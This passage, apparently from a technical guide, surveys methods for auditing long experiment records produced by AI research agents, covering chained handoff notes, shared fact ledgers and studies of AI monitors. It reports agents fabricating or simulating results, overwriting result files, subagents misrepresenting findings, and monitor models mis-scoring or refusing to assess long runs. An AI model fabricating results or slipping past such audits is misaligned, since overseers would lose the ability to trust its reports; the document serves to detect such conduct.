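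The rule fails when related passages use different names. The agent may have copied the test images and renamed them, or the script may load every file in a folder without naming any. Hashes of file contents would catch exact copies under new names, but not an image that the agent had cropped. A plan may call for five random seeds while the code loops over three, and the two passages may share no distinctive word. Names also change as data moves through a program. Sovrano and colleagues point out that judging a cross-site scripting flaw can involve following a user's input through several functions, files and even programming languages.

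Choosing pairs by similarity of meaning is not a reliable way around this problem because it can miss contradictions. Software can turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar content, and pair the closest matches. In Trummer's test, this method scored an F1 of 0 on the contradictions and 1 on matching advertisements with searches for the same goods. Trummer's explanation is that contradictory statements probably have dissimilar embeddings. The method also paired each text only with its closest match, so a longer list of candidates might have done better.

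Systems for large collections therefore use a search to find candidates and a language model to check them. *LegalWiz* (2025) does this to avoid comparing every pair of sentences in legal documents. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that alternates between searching and checking, so findings from one passage can guide the next search. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia, and people confirmed that 23 of the 44 contradicted something elsewhere in Wikipedia. The true number could be higher because the search may have missed some contradictions.

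On a harder benchmark, the same system ranked an inconsistent fact above a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. We probably can't infer much from this result about contradictions that are hard to find by searching, because Semnani and colleagues first discarded facts for which a simpler search found no contradictory text. This reduced 89,300 candidates to 1,880. Wikipedia is also easier to search than an experiment record in one respect, because two articles about the same person usually share the person's name.

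To test pair selection, an auditor needs planted errors that were chosen without using the selection rule. Selection limits the recall of the whole audit. If the rule keeps 80% of the pairs that reveal an error and the workers recognise 70% of those, recall is 56%. The auditor can also send the workers a random sample of the rejected pairs. If a record has 270 rejected pairs and only one reveals an error, a sample of 30 has an 11% chance of including it. Over 100 such records, the samples would include about 11 of the missed pairs, enough for a rough estimate of how often selection fails if the workers recognise the errors.

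## Passing notes from one window to the next

Reading windows in pairs or batches brings distant facts together, but it requires workers to read the record many times. A chain of workers reads it only once. Each worker reads one window along with a short handoff note from the previous worker, then writes an updated note for the next. A fact from window 2 can reach the worker on window 21 if every worker in between keeps it in the note.

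### The Chain-of-Agents algorithm

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Agents*, proposed this design for answering questions about long texts, summarising them, and completing code. Given a text and a question *q*, it works as follows:

1. The software cuts the text into windows *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ, each short enough for one call, and starts with an empty note *u*₀.
2. Each worker in turn reads the previous note, its own window and the question. It writes a new note that covers both the old note and the new text: *u*ᵢ = worker(*u*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ, *q*).
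3. The manager reads the question and the last note, *u*ₙ, and writes the answer.

The note, which the paper calls a communication unit, holds evidence for question answering, a summary of the text so far for summarization, and the names of functions and classes with short explanations for code completion. With most of the models, the software limited each note to 1,024 tokens.

In one printed example, the question is about the destination of space missions that Gary L. Bennett worked on. The first worker's note names three missions, Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses. The third worker adds that Ulysses explored the polar regions of the Sun, and the manager correctly answers "Sun". The third worker could connect this fact to Bennett because the note had already linked him to Ulysses. However, the third note omits two of Bennett's awards that the second note had included. That did no harm here,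 but a failed data load could disappear from an audit's notes just as easily.

The manager never receives the earlier notes. When Zhang and colleagues gave it all the notes, scores fell, which they attributed to conflicts between the notes. An auditor might still want the earlier notes, since such conflicts can point to errors.

### Results with the original models

The next table compares three designs using text-bison, a Google model that could read about 8,000 tokens. In the parallel design, each worker that found something useful in its window sent a note straight to the manager. Higher scores are better, but the tasks use different measures.

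| Task | Workers per text, on average | One call | Parallel workers | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 2.4 | 45.57 | 50.62 | 53.62 |
| Harder multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | 2.9 | 26.87 | 29.40 | 37.09 |
| Questions on books and film scripts (NarrativeQA) | 12.5 | 11.96 | 17.04 | 25.26 |
| Questions on research papers (Qasper) | 1.1 | 26.56 | 31.39 | 37.17 |
| Multiple choice on stories (QuALITY) | 1.3 | 61.86 | 64.20 | 65.42 |
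| Summaries of meetings (QMSum) | 2.6 | 15.45 | 15.19 | 16.77 |
| Summaries of government reports (GovReport) | 2.0 | 20.60 | 16.54 | 26.11 |
| Code completion (RepoBench-P) | 1.7 | 56.30 | 27.96 | 58.25 |

The chain scored highest on every task and also beat a search program that picked the most relevant passages. But the single call received only as much of each text as fitted into 8,000 tokens, so on books it lacked most of the evidence.

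Most of these chains were also very short. Seven of the eight tasks needed fewer than three workers on average, compared with 25 in the invented audit. On Qasper, the chain scored over ten points more than a single call, but passing notes can't explain most of that gain, because at most 12% of the papers could have needed a second worker. When the last worker answered directly, without a manager, the score was only 29.66, so separating the reading from the answering probably mattered more. The chain's lead over parallel workers on Qasper must also come mostly from something other than the notes, perhaps the different instructions.

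Tests with Claude 3 models used longer chains. On book summaries, which took 18.6 workers on average, Claude 3 Opus scored 17.47 with a chain and 14.00 when it read up to 200,000 tokens in one call. On NarrativeQA texts that fitted into one call, it scored 24.38 with a chain and 7.23 with a single call. The second score is surprisingly low for such a model, but part of the gap may reflect wordier answers rather than worse reading, because the measure counts words shared with a short reference answer.

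Zhang and colleagues also varied the window size for Claude 3 Haiku on NarrativeQA. Its score rose between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, then stayed at around 20 up to 128,000. Larger windows mean fewer handoffs, so if every handoff had lost much of the evidence, the score should have kept rising. But the larger windows may have been harder to read, cancelling out the benefit of fewer handoffs.

### Results with newer models

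In *COSMIR*, Gupta, Gowaiker and colleagues (2025) reran the chain with three newer models on questions about whole novels, using windows of 64,000 tokens and notes of up to 8,000. They also tested their own variant, COSMIR, which passes a list of open questions and facts from window to window instead of a free-form summary.

| Model | Multiple choice: one call | Chain | COSMIR | Free answers: one call | Chain | COSMIR |
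|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.31 | 86.03 | 87.33 | 36.05 | 47.62 | 50.74 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.28 | 72.49 | 74.23 | 17.59 | 40.47 | 43.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.33 | 65.07 | 65.93 | 35.99 | 38.12 | 40.76 |

The chain beat the single call in all six comparisons. But the software had removed the middle of the single call's text to shorten it to 128,000 tokens, so some of the difference comes from the missing text. COSMIR scored one to three points higher than the plain chain and needed three times as many model calls.

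Qwen3-14B did much worse with the plain chain in a later experiment with smaller windows. In *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the same models multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark, again with notes of up to 8,000 tokens but with windows of only 8,000. GPT-4.1 scored 82.84, close to its earlier result, while Qwen3-14B scored 24.89, no better than guessing among four options. Windows an eighth of the size mean about eight times as many handoffs, and rewriting the notes that often may have hurt the smaller model's accuracy. The handoffs can't be assumed to explain the whole drop, because the second experiment also limited Qwen's reasoning to 4,000 tokens and may not have used exactly the same questions.

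### Why an open search is harder

The worker reading about Bennett can infer from the question that his missions matter and his awards probably don't, but a worker in an audit has no such question to guide it.

Even a specific question doesn't always help. An example in *COSMIR* asks where two characters in a novel, Kiara and Carter, first met. Early in the book, Kiara fights an unnamed pale young gentleman in a garden. Many windows later, the book reveals that he was Carter. A worker summarising the early chapter has little reason to keep a fight with a stranger. According to Gupta and colleagues, chains with free-form notes often drop such a scene or fail to connect it to the later passage. Error B has the same structure.

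More specific questions seem to reduce the loss. COSMIR gained least over the plain chain on multiple choice, where the workers could already see from the answer options what evidence to look for. The results for summarising government reports, the only task in the first table without a question, also suggest this. The chain scored 26.11 on that task, only slightly above the 25.38 of a simpler parallel method in which the workers voted on an answer. This is weak evidence, however, because the chains had only about two workers.

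Handoff notes can also spread mistakes. If the worker on window 3 wrongly writes that the agent trained on test data, the 22 workers after it will read that claim, and some may interpret ordinary code as confirmation. Several later flags could then come from one misreading, so an auditor shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

### How much a chain loses

Suppose each handoff has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, independently of the others. A note that window 2 contains a test list must pass through 19 handoffs to reach the worker on window 21, so its chance of getting there is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. To raise that to 90%, each handoff would need about a 99.4% chance of keeping the note.

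The next table applies the same calculation to the three cross-window errors. For error D, it gives the average number of runs still in the note when the note reaches the worker on the paper, assuming the 24 runs are spread evenly over windows 5 to 22.

| Kept at each handoff | Error B: the failed load reaches window 13 | Error C: the test list reaches window 21 | Error D: runs that reach window 25 |
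|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 14% | 8 of 24 |
| 95% | 95% | 38% | 14 of 24 |
| 99% | 99% | 83% | 21 of 24 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 24 of 24 |

A chain works well for error B if the first worker decides the failed load is worth mentioning. It also works for error D, because even at 90% enough runs survive to refute the paper's claim of three. If the notes also record which run was in progress when a window ended, the next worker won't count that run again.

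Real handoffs are not independent, and some details are much easier to lose than others. If half of all details always survive and the other half survive each handoff 90% of the time, the average is still 95% per handoff. After 19 handoffs, 57% of the details would remain. But cross-window errors depend on details that look harmless, and those would mostly be in the fragile half, of which only 14% would remain.

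Results from *MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026) fit this uneven pattern. The paper tested MemAgent, a trained version of the chain in which a single model reads windows of 5,000 tokens and rewrites a short memory after each. The table shows the percentage of multi-step questions MemAgent answered correctly with a small four-billion-parameter Qwen model. For comparison, it includes the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro without a chain, and the MemReread method, which can reread the text.

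| Length of text | Windows | MemAgent | MemReread | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| 32,000 | 7 | 43.8 | 59.4 | 70.3 |
| 128,000 | 26 | 39.8 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| 512,000 | About 100 | 35.2 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| 1 million | About 200 | 39.8 | 45.3 | 25.8 |

MemAgent lost 24 points between two and seven windows, but very little more between seven and 200. If each handoff lost 5% of the facts, a fact from the middle of the longest text would reach the end less than 1% of the time, and the score should have kept falling. It seems more likely that the model kept obviously relevant facts almost indefinitely and dropped the others early. Guesses and the model's own knowledge may also have kept the score from falling further. The percentages are consistent with 128 questions per length, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

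Once a worker has left something out, later workers can do little about it. Gupta and colleagues tested this in COSMIR by using Qwen3-14B to pick facts out of the windows and GPT-4.1 for every other job. On free-form answers to questions about novels, the mixed system scored 42.81, much closer to the 40.76 of an all-Qwen system than to the 50.74 of an all-GPT-4.1 one. It would therefore make little sense to save money on an audit by using a weak model for the workers and a strong one for the manager.

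Longer notes leave more room for harmless details, but they use a lot of tokens. If all 25 workers in the invented audit write 8,000-token notes, they write 200,000 tokens in total, and the next worker or the manager has to read each note. Notes of 1,000 tokens would add only 25,000 tokens of writing and 25,000 of reading.

### Late facts and early windows

A chain passes information in only one direction. The worker on window 21 can use a note about window 2, but no worker rereads window 2 after learning what window 21 contains. *Realize What Matters* (2026) describes this as a weakness of MemAgent, which can't revisit or reinterpret earlier text as its understanding changes.

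Ji and colleagues built a test around this weakness. They placed the only fact with an explicit link to the question late in a long text, after other facts that the answer also required, so the model read those earlier facts without any sign that they mattered. Letting it reread the text improved its answers, and additional rereadings improved them further. In MemReread, the model checks its final note for gaps, writes a narrower question about what is missing, and rereads the text from the start with that question. At 128,000 tokens, this method scored 54.7 with at most three rereadings, compared with 39.8 for MemAgent. In an audit, a model whose note mentions a training list could then ask where the test list is.

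A backward chain, which starts at the last window, can also bring late facts to early windows. This is appealing for an experiment record because the paper comes last. The worker on window 25 would note the paper's claim that there were only three runs, and the workers on earlier windows could each check their own window against it.

Zhang and colleagues tested backward reading with text-bison on seven of their tasks, and it scored lower than forward reading on all seven. The largest drop was on MuSiQue, from 37.09 to 29.77. Random order scored slightly higher than forward reading on three tasks, including HotpotQA (56.05 against 53.62), whose texts are collections of separate passages. Order matters more in a story, and also in an experiment record, where a worker reading backward would see a script's result before the script itself.

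They also ran a forward and a backward chain on the same text and had a model choose the more reliable final note. This beat the forward chain alone on only two of the seven tasks. Using the correct answers to pick the better chain every time would have raised the score to 62.12 on HotpotQA and 48.02 on MuSiQue. So the two chains often succeeded on different questions, but the model couldn't reliably pick the better one.

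An audit can keep the findings of both chains and check each one. This would raise recall but also produce more false alarms. Some of the gain would come from reading twice rather than from changing direction. On NarrativeQA, picking the best of five forward chains would have scored 39.89, and picking the best of five chains in random orders 39.58. On HotpotQA, random orders did better, with 75.73 against 67.07 for forward chains.

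Gupta and colleagues ordered the windows by content. Their software measures how similar each pair of windows is, links the most similar ones into a tree, and reads outward from the window closest to the question. Related windows then tend to have fewer handoffs between them. On the multiple-choice questions, this order scored higher than document order by 5.4 points for Qwen3-14B, 5.1 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.2 for GPT-4.1.

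These gains are less certain than they look. The percentages for GPT-4.1 fit 111 correct answers out of 134 in document order and 114 in the new order, a difference of only three answers. GPT-4.1 mini scored 65.22 in document order in the main comparison but about 73 in two follow-up tests. Those tests changed only how the software measured similarity, which document order doesn't use, so different sets of questions or chance must have moved the score by more than the reordering did. An open audit also has no question to start from, although the software could start from the paper. Like cutting by topic, this method loses the order of events.

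### Carrying a list of questions

Questions help workers decide what to keep, so an auditor can supply some. In COSMIR, a planner breaks the user's question into smaller ones. Some target particular facts, and others are deliberately broad, to catch facts that the narrow ones would miss. Each worker adds facts from its window, draws conclusions from the facts collected so far, then removes answered questions from the list and adds new ones.

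An audit could instead carry a fixed list of questions. These could cover the facts about runs and data files that parallel workers would report, the metric named in the plan, and what the agent did after each failed step. The last question would keep the failed load of error B in the note until a worker found out how the agent had dealt with it. COSMIR's workers can add questions that nobody anticipated, but if a question first arises in window 21, window 2 has already been read without it.

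When the collected facts exceed their space limit, COSMIR's software deletes the oldest ones first, which would need to change for an audit. In the invented record, the test list from window 2 would be among the first facts deleted, long before any worker saw the training list. An audit could instead delete facts on settled questions first and keep those on open questions, whatever their age.

The auditor can also take questions from the paper. Before the workers start, a model lists the paper's main claims, such as the number of runs, the size of the training set and the metric, and every worker receives this list with its window. A list of 500 tokens would add only 12,500 tokens of reading in the invented record. The workers would learn what the paper claims without a backward chain, and they wouldn't need a forward one either, since they could all receive the list at once. The list would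 expose error D if every worker reported the runs it saw, and perhaps error B if the paper stated the intended size of the training set. Error C would remain hidden unless the paper described how the agent had divided the data.

### The sliding memory of STITCH

STITCH, the system that cuts coding agents' logs at safe steps, combines a chain with ordinary map-reduce reports. Each worker reads one window, *B*ₖ, and a compressed memory of what came before, *m*ₖ₋₁, then writes two things:

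(*S*ₖ, *m*ₖ) = worker(*B*ₖ, *m*ₖ₋₁)

The list *S*ₖ contains the subtasks in the window. For each one, the worker gives its first and last steps, a summary of what the agent was trying to do, and a score for how well the agent reasoned and how efficiently it worked. The new memory, *m*ₖ, summarises the state of the run at the end of the window. The memory is empty before the first window.

The manager then receives the lists from all the windows and gives the whole run a global score:

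global score = manager(*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ ∪ … ∪ *S*ₙ)

In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the global score takes into account whether the agent's strategy was coherent, how much of the task it completed, and whether it got stuck in loops. A run with a poor global score can still contain subtasks good enough to use as training data.

In Chain-of-Agents, a finding from window 9 reaches the manager only if every later worker passes it on. In STITCH, the finding goes into *S*₉, which no later worker can rewrite. The memory only helps the next worker understand its window and never reaches the manager. This is better for an audit because the chain can't lose a finding once a worker has recorded it. But it can still lose a harmless detail that would have led to a finding. If the test list is mentioned only in the memory and a later worker drops the mention, neither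 the worker on window 21 nor the manager will learn that the list exists.

A summary of the latest state is well suited to error B. After window 12, it could record that a data file failed to load and the agent hasn't yet fixed it, which the next worker needs to know. It is less suited to error C, because a list of files from 19 windows earlier has little to do with the current state of the run. The paper doesn't compare STITCH with a version that has no memory, so its results don't show how much the memory contributes.

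### The loss of speed

Each worker in a chain has to wait for the one before it. The invented audit needs 26 calls in a row with a chain, but only two with parallel workers. At 30 seconds per call, the chain takes 13 minutes instead of one. STITCH's workers also have to wait, because each needs the previous memory. A forward and a backward chain can run at the same time, so using both doubles the amount of reading without making the wait longer.

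Several short chains would be faster and lose less information. With five chains of five windows each, the audit needs only six calls in a row, or three minutes, and the manager reads five final notes. At 95% per handoff, the manager would learn of both the test list in window 2 and the training list in window 21 63% of the time. In a single chain, the worker on window 21 would learn of the test list 38% of the time. However, the manager would have to connect the two lists from the notes alone, whereas that worker could read the training list itself. No note would pass between four pairs of neighbouring windows, so an error like B at one of those boundaries would be as hard to find as in a parallel audit, unless the windows there overlapped.

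## A shared ledger of facts

In a chain, a fact is lost if any worker leaves it out of the next handoff note. A ledger avoids this because all the workers add facts to one structured list, note where each one appears in the record, and don't rewrite earlier entries.

The workers' task also changes. They fill in a fixed form for every run, file list, failed step and reported number they see, instead of deciding whether something in their window is wrong. A later step compares the entries. The worker on window 12 doesn't have to guess that the failed load in error B will matter, because workers record every failed load.

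### A form for experiment records

The table shows a possible form, with three rows of the ledger written out as columns.

| Field | Test list (error C) | One of the 24 runs (error D) | Claim in the paper (error D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of entry | File list | Run | Claim |
| Run identifier | None | 14 March, 09:22:07 | Not stated |
| Code version | a41f | c07e | Not stated |
| Dataset and split | Images, test | Images, test | Images, test |
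| File path | data/test.txt | logs/out.txt | paper.tex |
| Seed | None | 11 | Not stated |
| Metric | Number of entries | Accuracy | Number of runs |
| Value | 2,000 | 0.81 | 3 |
| Position in the record | Tokens 18,200 to 30,100 | Tokens 171,300 to 171,900 | Tokens 391,050 to 391,080 |

The runs in the invented record have no numbers, so the software must create identifiers for them. A run's start time works well if the log prints it, because it stays the same when the agent rereads an old log or when two overlapping windows contain the run. Each entry should also include the exact line it came from and, for a file, a hash of its contents. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a similar minimum for research agents, including a stable identifier, a hash and a timestamp for every item, and a link from each claim to the exact value that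 supports it.

Ordinary code can fill in much of the ledger. Results files usually store numbers under column headers or named keys, so a program can copy them without misreading them. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a system for financial filings that extracts all table data with code instead of a model. An auditor still needs models to read plans, free-form logs and the paper that reports the experiments.

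At 20 entries per window and 60 tokens per entry, the ledger for the invented record would take 30,000 tokens, four times as many as the ordinary reports. No model has to read all of it, since the auditor can query it like a database.

### What code can compare and what needs a model

| Comparison | Made by |
|---|---|
| Do the results file and the paper give the same value for the same run and metric? | Code |
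| Do a training list and a test list share entries? | Code |
| How many runs does the record contain? | Code |
| Did the script load as many examples as the plan called for? | Code |
| Did the agent choose its method before or after the first test score? | Code, if the entries have times |
| Do two names refer to the same dataset? | Code if the files are identical, otherwise a model |
| Do two runs belong to the same experiment? | A model |
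| Does a code change invalidate an earlier result? | A model |
| Does the paper's wording disclose what the agent did? | A model |

The fourth comparison would expose error B, provided the plan states the size of the training set.

The simplest program groups entries that describe the same thing and flags any group with more than one value. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) tested this on short reference documents, using Mistral Small 4 to extract the facts. The program flagged none of the 545 groups from the five original documents, and 58 of 882 groups after altered copies were added. The first result is only weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because each original covered a different subject and they probably shared few facts.

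A program shouldn't compare ledger entries that differ in certain ways. The software in *Actions with Receipts* (2026) does not compare two sets of runs if they used different models, prompts or data versions, and it lists the fields that differ. An audit could apply the same test to comparisons in the paper being audited. If the paper reports that method A beat method B, the program would check whether both ran on the same data.

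### Finding errors C and D

For error C, the worker on window 2 writes an entry for the test list and the worker on window 21 writes one for the training list. Each entry records the list's position without copying out the names. A program then finds every training list and test list for the same dataset, opens each at its recorded position, and looks for shared names. It would find all 40 almost instantly. Without the positions, the ledger would contain only two entries for lists of ordinary length, and the program could not detect the error.

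However, both entries have to be in the ledger. The extractor González and Díaz used recovered 34 of the 40 facts they had chosen in advance (85%). If each worker independently had an 85% chance of recording its list, the ledger would contain both lists about 72% of the time. This is only an illustration, because experiment records may be easier or harder to extract from than reference documents.

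For error D, the program counts the distinct run identifiers and compares the total with the paper's claim. At the same 85% rate, the ledger would hold about 20 of the 24 runs, enough to refute a claim of three. If the three runs in the paper are also the three with the best test scores, chance is an unlikely explanation, because there are 2,024 ways to choose three runs from 24.

A model or a person still has to check whether the other 21 runs were attempts at the same experiment. Some could be quick trials on less data, and the paper might reasonably leave those out of its average. But even those trials would contradict a statement that there were no other runs of any kind.

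Counting also works only if every run was recorded. Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, describes a system in which a program outside the agent's control adds one entry for each trial, whatever the outcome. The program creates a marker file before the trial starts and deletes it when the trial ends. If the trial crashes, the leftover file forces the program to record a failure before anything else can run. Wong used this system for 1,445 trials on six machine-learning tasks, all of which have complete entries.

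To show what a weaker log would miss, Wong ran another 50 trials on two of the tasks without recording failures. The 43 trials that failed were therefore missing from the log. All 30 trials on one task failed, so its log was empty. An auditor who counted the entries would have found seven trials and had no reason to suspect more. The 43 missing trials don't indicate how much a typical log loses, because Wong picked the tasks for their different failure rates.

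### Matching a reported number to its run

Checking a number from the paper takes more than finding the same value in the ledger, because that value may belong to a different run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled by hand 256 numbers in 18 papers that AI agents had written about open problems in the sciences. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that accepted any number found in the files let through 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

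Their own checker uses no language model and works in three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the results files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It scores how well the words around the number match the words attached to each entry, such as column headers and file names.
3. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different, false values. It certifies the number only if the real value scores at least 0.12 and higher than every false one.

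If *C* is the set of words around the number and *E* is the set attached to the entry, the score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

For example, if *C* has eight words, *E* has five, and they share three, the score is 3/(√10 × √8), or about 0.34. The false values are a check against files with so many similar numbers that almost any value would have a plausible match.

In one paper, the agent reported a result of 0.1000. The value appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting, with a match score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it. The human annotators also concluded that the number came from the wrong source.

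Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also sound (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so treating every uncertified number as an error would mostly raise false alarms. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the best-matching entries for each number, it confirmed more of the sound numbers than the checker did but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. They recommend using both the checker and the model.

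Using separate fields for run, metric and split should match facts more reliably than counting shared words, but this wasn't tested. Cross-checking also works only on facts that appear more than once. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) reports that just over 20% of numerical facts in companies' disclosure documents are repeated. An experiment record probably repeats a larger share, because the same score can appear in a log, a results file, the agent's notes and the paper.

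### Tests on large collections of documents

*SLIDERS* (Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from a ledger of this kind. A model designs the fields to fit the question. Workers then fill them in chunk by chunk, recording the source passage and a reason for each value. Another model writes database queries that group related entries, merge duplicates and settle conflicts.

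They compared the ledger with other methods on texts short enough for GPT-4.1 to read in one call. The ledger and the chain both used GPT-4.1 mini for the workers and GPT-4.1 for the other steps.

| Method | Questions on financial filings (FinanceBench) | Questions on several documents (Loong) | Combining facts from a whole text (Oolong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 82.00 | 76.74 | 45.56 |
| Chain of workers | 71.30 | 54.46 | 17.11 |
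| Ledger | 89.67 | 78.57 | 64.67 |

The ledger scored highest on all three tests. Its lead was largest on Oolong, the test closest to error D because a model has to classify many separate entries and combine the results. The chain did worse than a single call on all three, unlike in most earlier comparisons.

Tidying the ledger helped most when the ledger was large. When Joshi and colleagues removed that step, the score fell from 78.91 to 60.50 on 100 Wikipedia articles and from 55.22 to 35.81 on 100 financial reports. Even the full system had trouble with exact counts because it sometimes misjudged borderline cases or left duplicates in place.

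When two entries disagree, SLIDERS usually keeps one value. In an audit, that would remove the evidence of an error, such as when a plan lists five seeds but the log lists three. Auditing software should instead merge true duplicates but keep all conflicting entries.

### The Paranoid Monitors study

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests a ledger on agent runs that involve bank transfers rather than research. In each run, an agent reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. Monitors rate each run from 1 (not suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious).

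The original runs were about 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long. The researchers extended them to more than 50,000 by adding email and file searches, and placed harmful actions at the beginning, middle or end. Each harmful run had an otherwise identical harmless counterpart. There were 20 runs for every combination of length range and position.

Their main measure is the suspicion gap:

Δ = mean score of harmful runs − mean score of harmless runs

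A good monitor has a large positive gap. The standard monitors read the whole run with general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour. Beyond 30,000 tokens, they rated the harmless runs as more suspicious than the harmful ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap had shrunk to almost zero at 50,000 tokens.

The ledger method splits the work into two stages:

1. One model reads the whole run and fills in a form with the facts that bear on a particular rule, such as what the user asked for and what the agent did. Its instructions describe it as a neutral log parser.
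2. A second model sees only the completed form and gives the score from 1 to 5.

With this method, Sonnet 4.5 kept a gap of more than 1.5 points on most of the four kinds of check at over 50,000 tokens. All seven Claude models in the study, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, improved at checking whether the agent had respected a restriction set by the user. The weakest model, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder checks, despite the claim in the abstract that the ledger restored calibration in every model.

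The ledger also reduced refusals. In checks that required counting related payments, Haiku 4.5 refused to assess 80 to 100% of the runs under the standard instructions. The neutral wording avoided these refusals.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from separating facts from judgment. The standard monitor had to look for anything suspicious, while the ledger's instructions named the rule to check. Giving the standard monitor the same rule might have improved it too, but Yang and colleagues didn't report that comparison. On three of the four forms, the first model also had to give a pass or fail verdict, and the second model had instructions to "Trust the Ledger", so the first model had already done most of the judging in those cases.

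The form for counting payments was the only one without a verdict. With that form, the second model sometimes gave harmful runs low scores because the neutral list didn't show why the count mattered. Error D poses the same problem, so the auditor needs explicit comparison rules as well as a list of facts.

The first model also read each run in a single call, so the study doesn't show how well a ledger works when separate workers fill it in from windows.

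### Facts that the form leaves out

Workers leave out facts that have no field. In Wong's experiments, each series of trials was meant to start from the same training script. The ledger had no field for this, but it stored hashes of the files, which showed that some series had started from the script left behind by the previous one. Hashes are useful because they reveal changes that nobody predicted.

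In some of Wong's trials, the agent repeatedly edited the batch size in the script, but the program took that setting from elsewhere, so the edits did nothing. A form with a field for only the script's batch size would record changes that never took effect, so it should also have a field for the settings the program printed when it ran.

To find such gaps, the auditor can have a second worker report on a random sample of windows without using the form. Any important fact in these reports that doesn't fit an existing field suggests a field to add.

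### One thing under two names

The program that González and Díaz tested ignores capital letters and accents when it compares names, but it would treat "Spain" and "Kingdom of Spain" as different countries. A person who compared 27 facts from the original documents with those from the altered copies found counterparts for 24. The program would probably match fewer, because the person also counted different wordings as matches, such as "exact value" and "precise value".

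In an audit, using two names for the same thing can hide an error or create a false one. If the test set appears as "test" in one ledger entry and "holdout" in another, the program may never compare the right lists. If one run has two identifiers, the count for error D will be too high. Joshi and colleagues had this duplication problem with their financial reports. Their system left 16 entities with more than one row, and only 49% of the rows in the finished table were correct.

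Hashes identify exact copies of a file. For everything else, the software can list the names that appear in only one or two entries and have a model look for likely matches. The software should store each match as a separate entry so the auditor can undo a wrong one.

Two entries may also use the same name for different things, such as the accuracy of one model before and after further training. González and Díaz point out that a missing date can make such entries appear to conflict, and including a time or code version in each entry prevents many of these false conflicts.

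### Wrong entries that later steps trust

Joshi and colleagues found that a model may invent a plausible value when a chunk doesn't contain one, because a fixed form requires an answer. Their system therefore first checks whether the chunk contains anything relevant and skips the form if it doesn't. An audit's form should also accept "not stated" in every field.

A cut between chunks can also make a correctly copied number wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning* gives the example of a table header that reads "in millions". A worker that receives the later text without this header would record values a million times too small. An experiment log might state only once that all losses are averages over five runs.

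A simple program first checks that the quoted line appears at the stated position and contains the recorded value. This catches invented numbers but misses real numbers with the wrong label, such as a validation score entered as a test score. To catch mislabeled numbers, a second worker can fill in the form for a sample of windows without seeing the first worker's entries, and the auditor can reread the source wherever the two disagree.

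A model that is told to check can catch some of these mistakes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The agent in charge was told to double-check their work, and it caught all five. The second model in the *Paranoid Monitors* study was given the opposite instruction and would have had no way to notice a wrong entry.

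### Values that someone has overwritten

Agents often write each new result to the same file. If the ledger keeps only the latest value for each path, it loses the earlier runs and the evidence for error D. Merging entries too eagerly has the same effect.

The remedy is a ledger in which nobody can change or delete an entry. In *Assay* (2026), a system for checking AI-written software, a correction is a new entry that refers to the old one. Assay signs every entry with a secret key. In a supervised deployment, the agent never sees this key, so it can't alter the ledger without being detected.

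This protects the ledger, but not the files that the agent overwrote before the audit began. The hashes and values in the ledger can reveal those overwrites. If results.json contained 0.79 in window 14 and 0.85 in window 19, there should be a run in between that explains the change.

### Logs that are themselves false

A ledger can be accurate and complete and still describe an experiment that never took place. *PRBench* (2026) tested agents on reproducing physics papers. Some agents wrote believable simulation code, ran into errors, and then filled the output files with fixed numbers or values from a fitted curve. In one case, the scripts that drew the figures never used the simulation. The ledger entries for such a run would agree with each other and with the paper. Dong's program for tracing numbers missed errors for the same reason.

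*MLR-Bench* (2025) reports that its agent failed to run an experiment and generated simulated results instead. The researchers discovered this from the execution logs. To make such cases easier to detect, the ledger entry for each results file should name the script that produced the file and the data the script read. A program can then flag any file with no script listed, and a model can read each listed script to see whether it computes the values or just writes them out.

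The most direct check is to run the script again and compare the output. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that must supply one command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model. Running that command proves little if it starts from a results file containing invented numbers, so the rerun has to start from the original data. Repeating every experiment could take as much work as the original project, but an auditor can rerun those behind the paper's main claims and a few others chosen at random.

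## Returning to the raw record after the first pass

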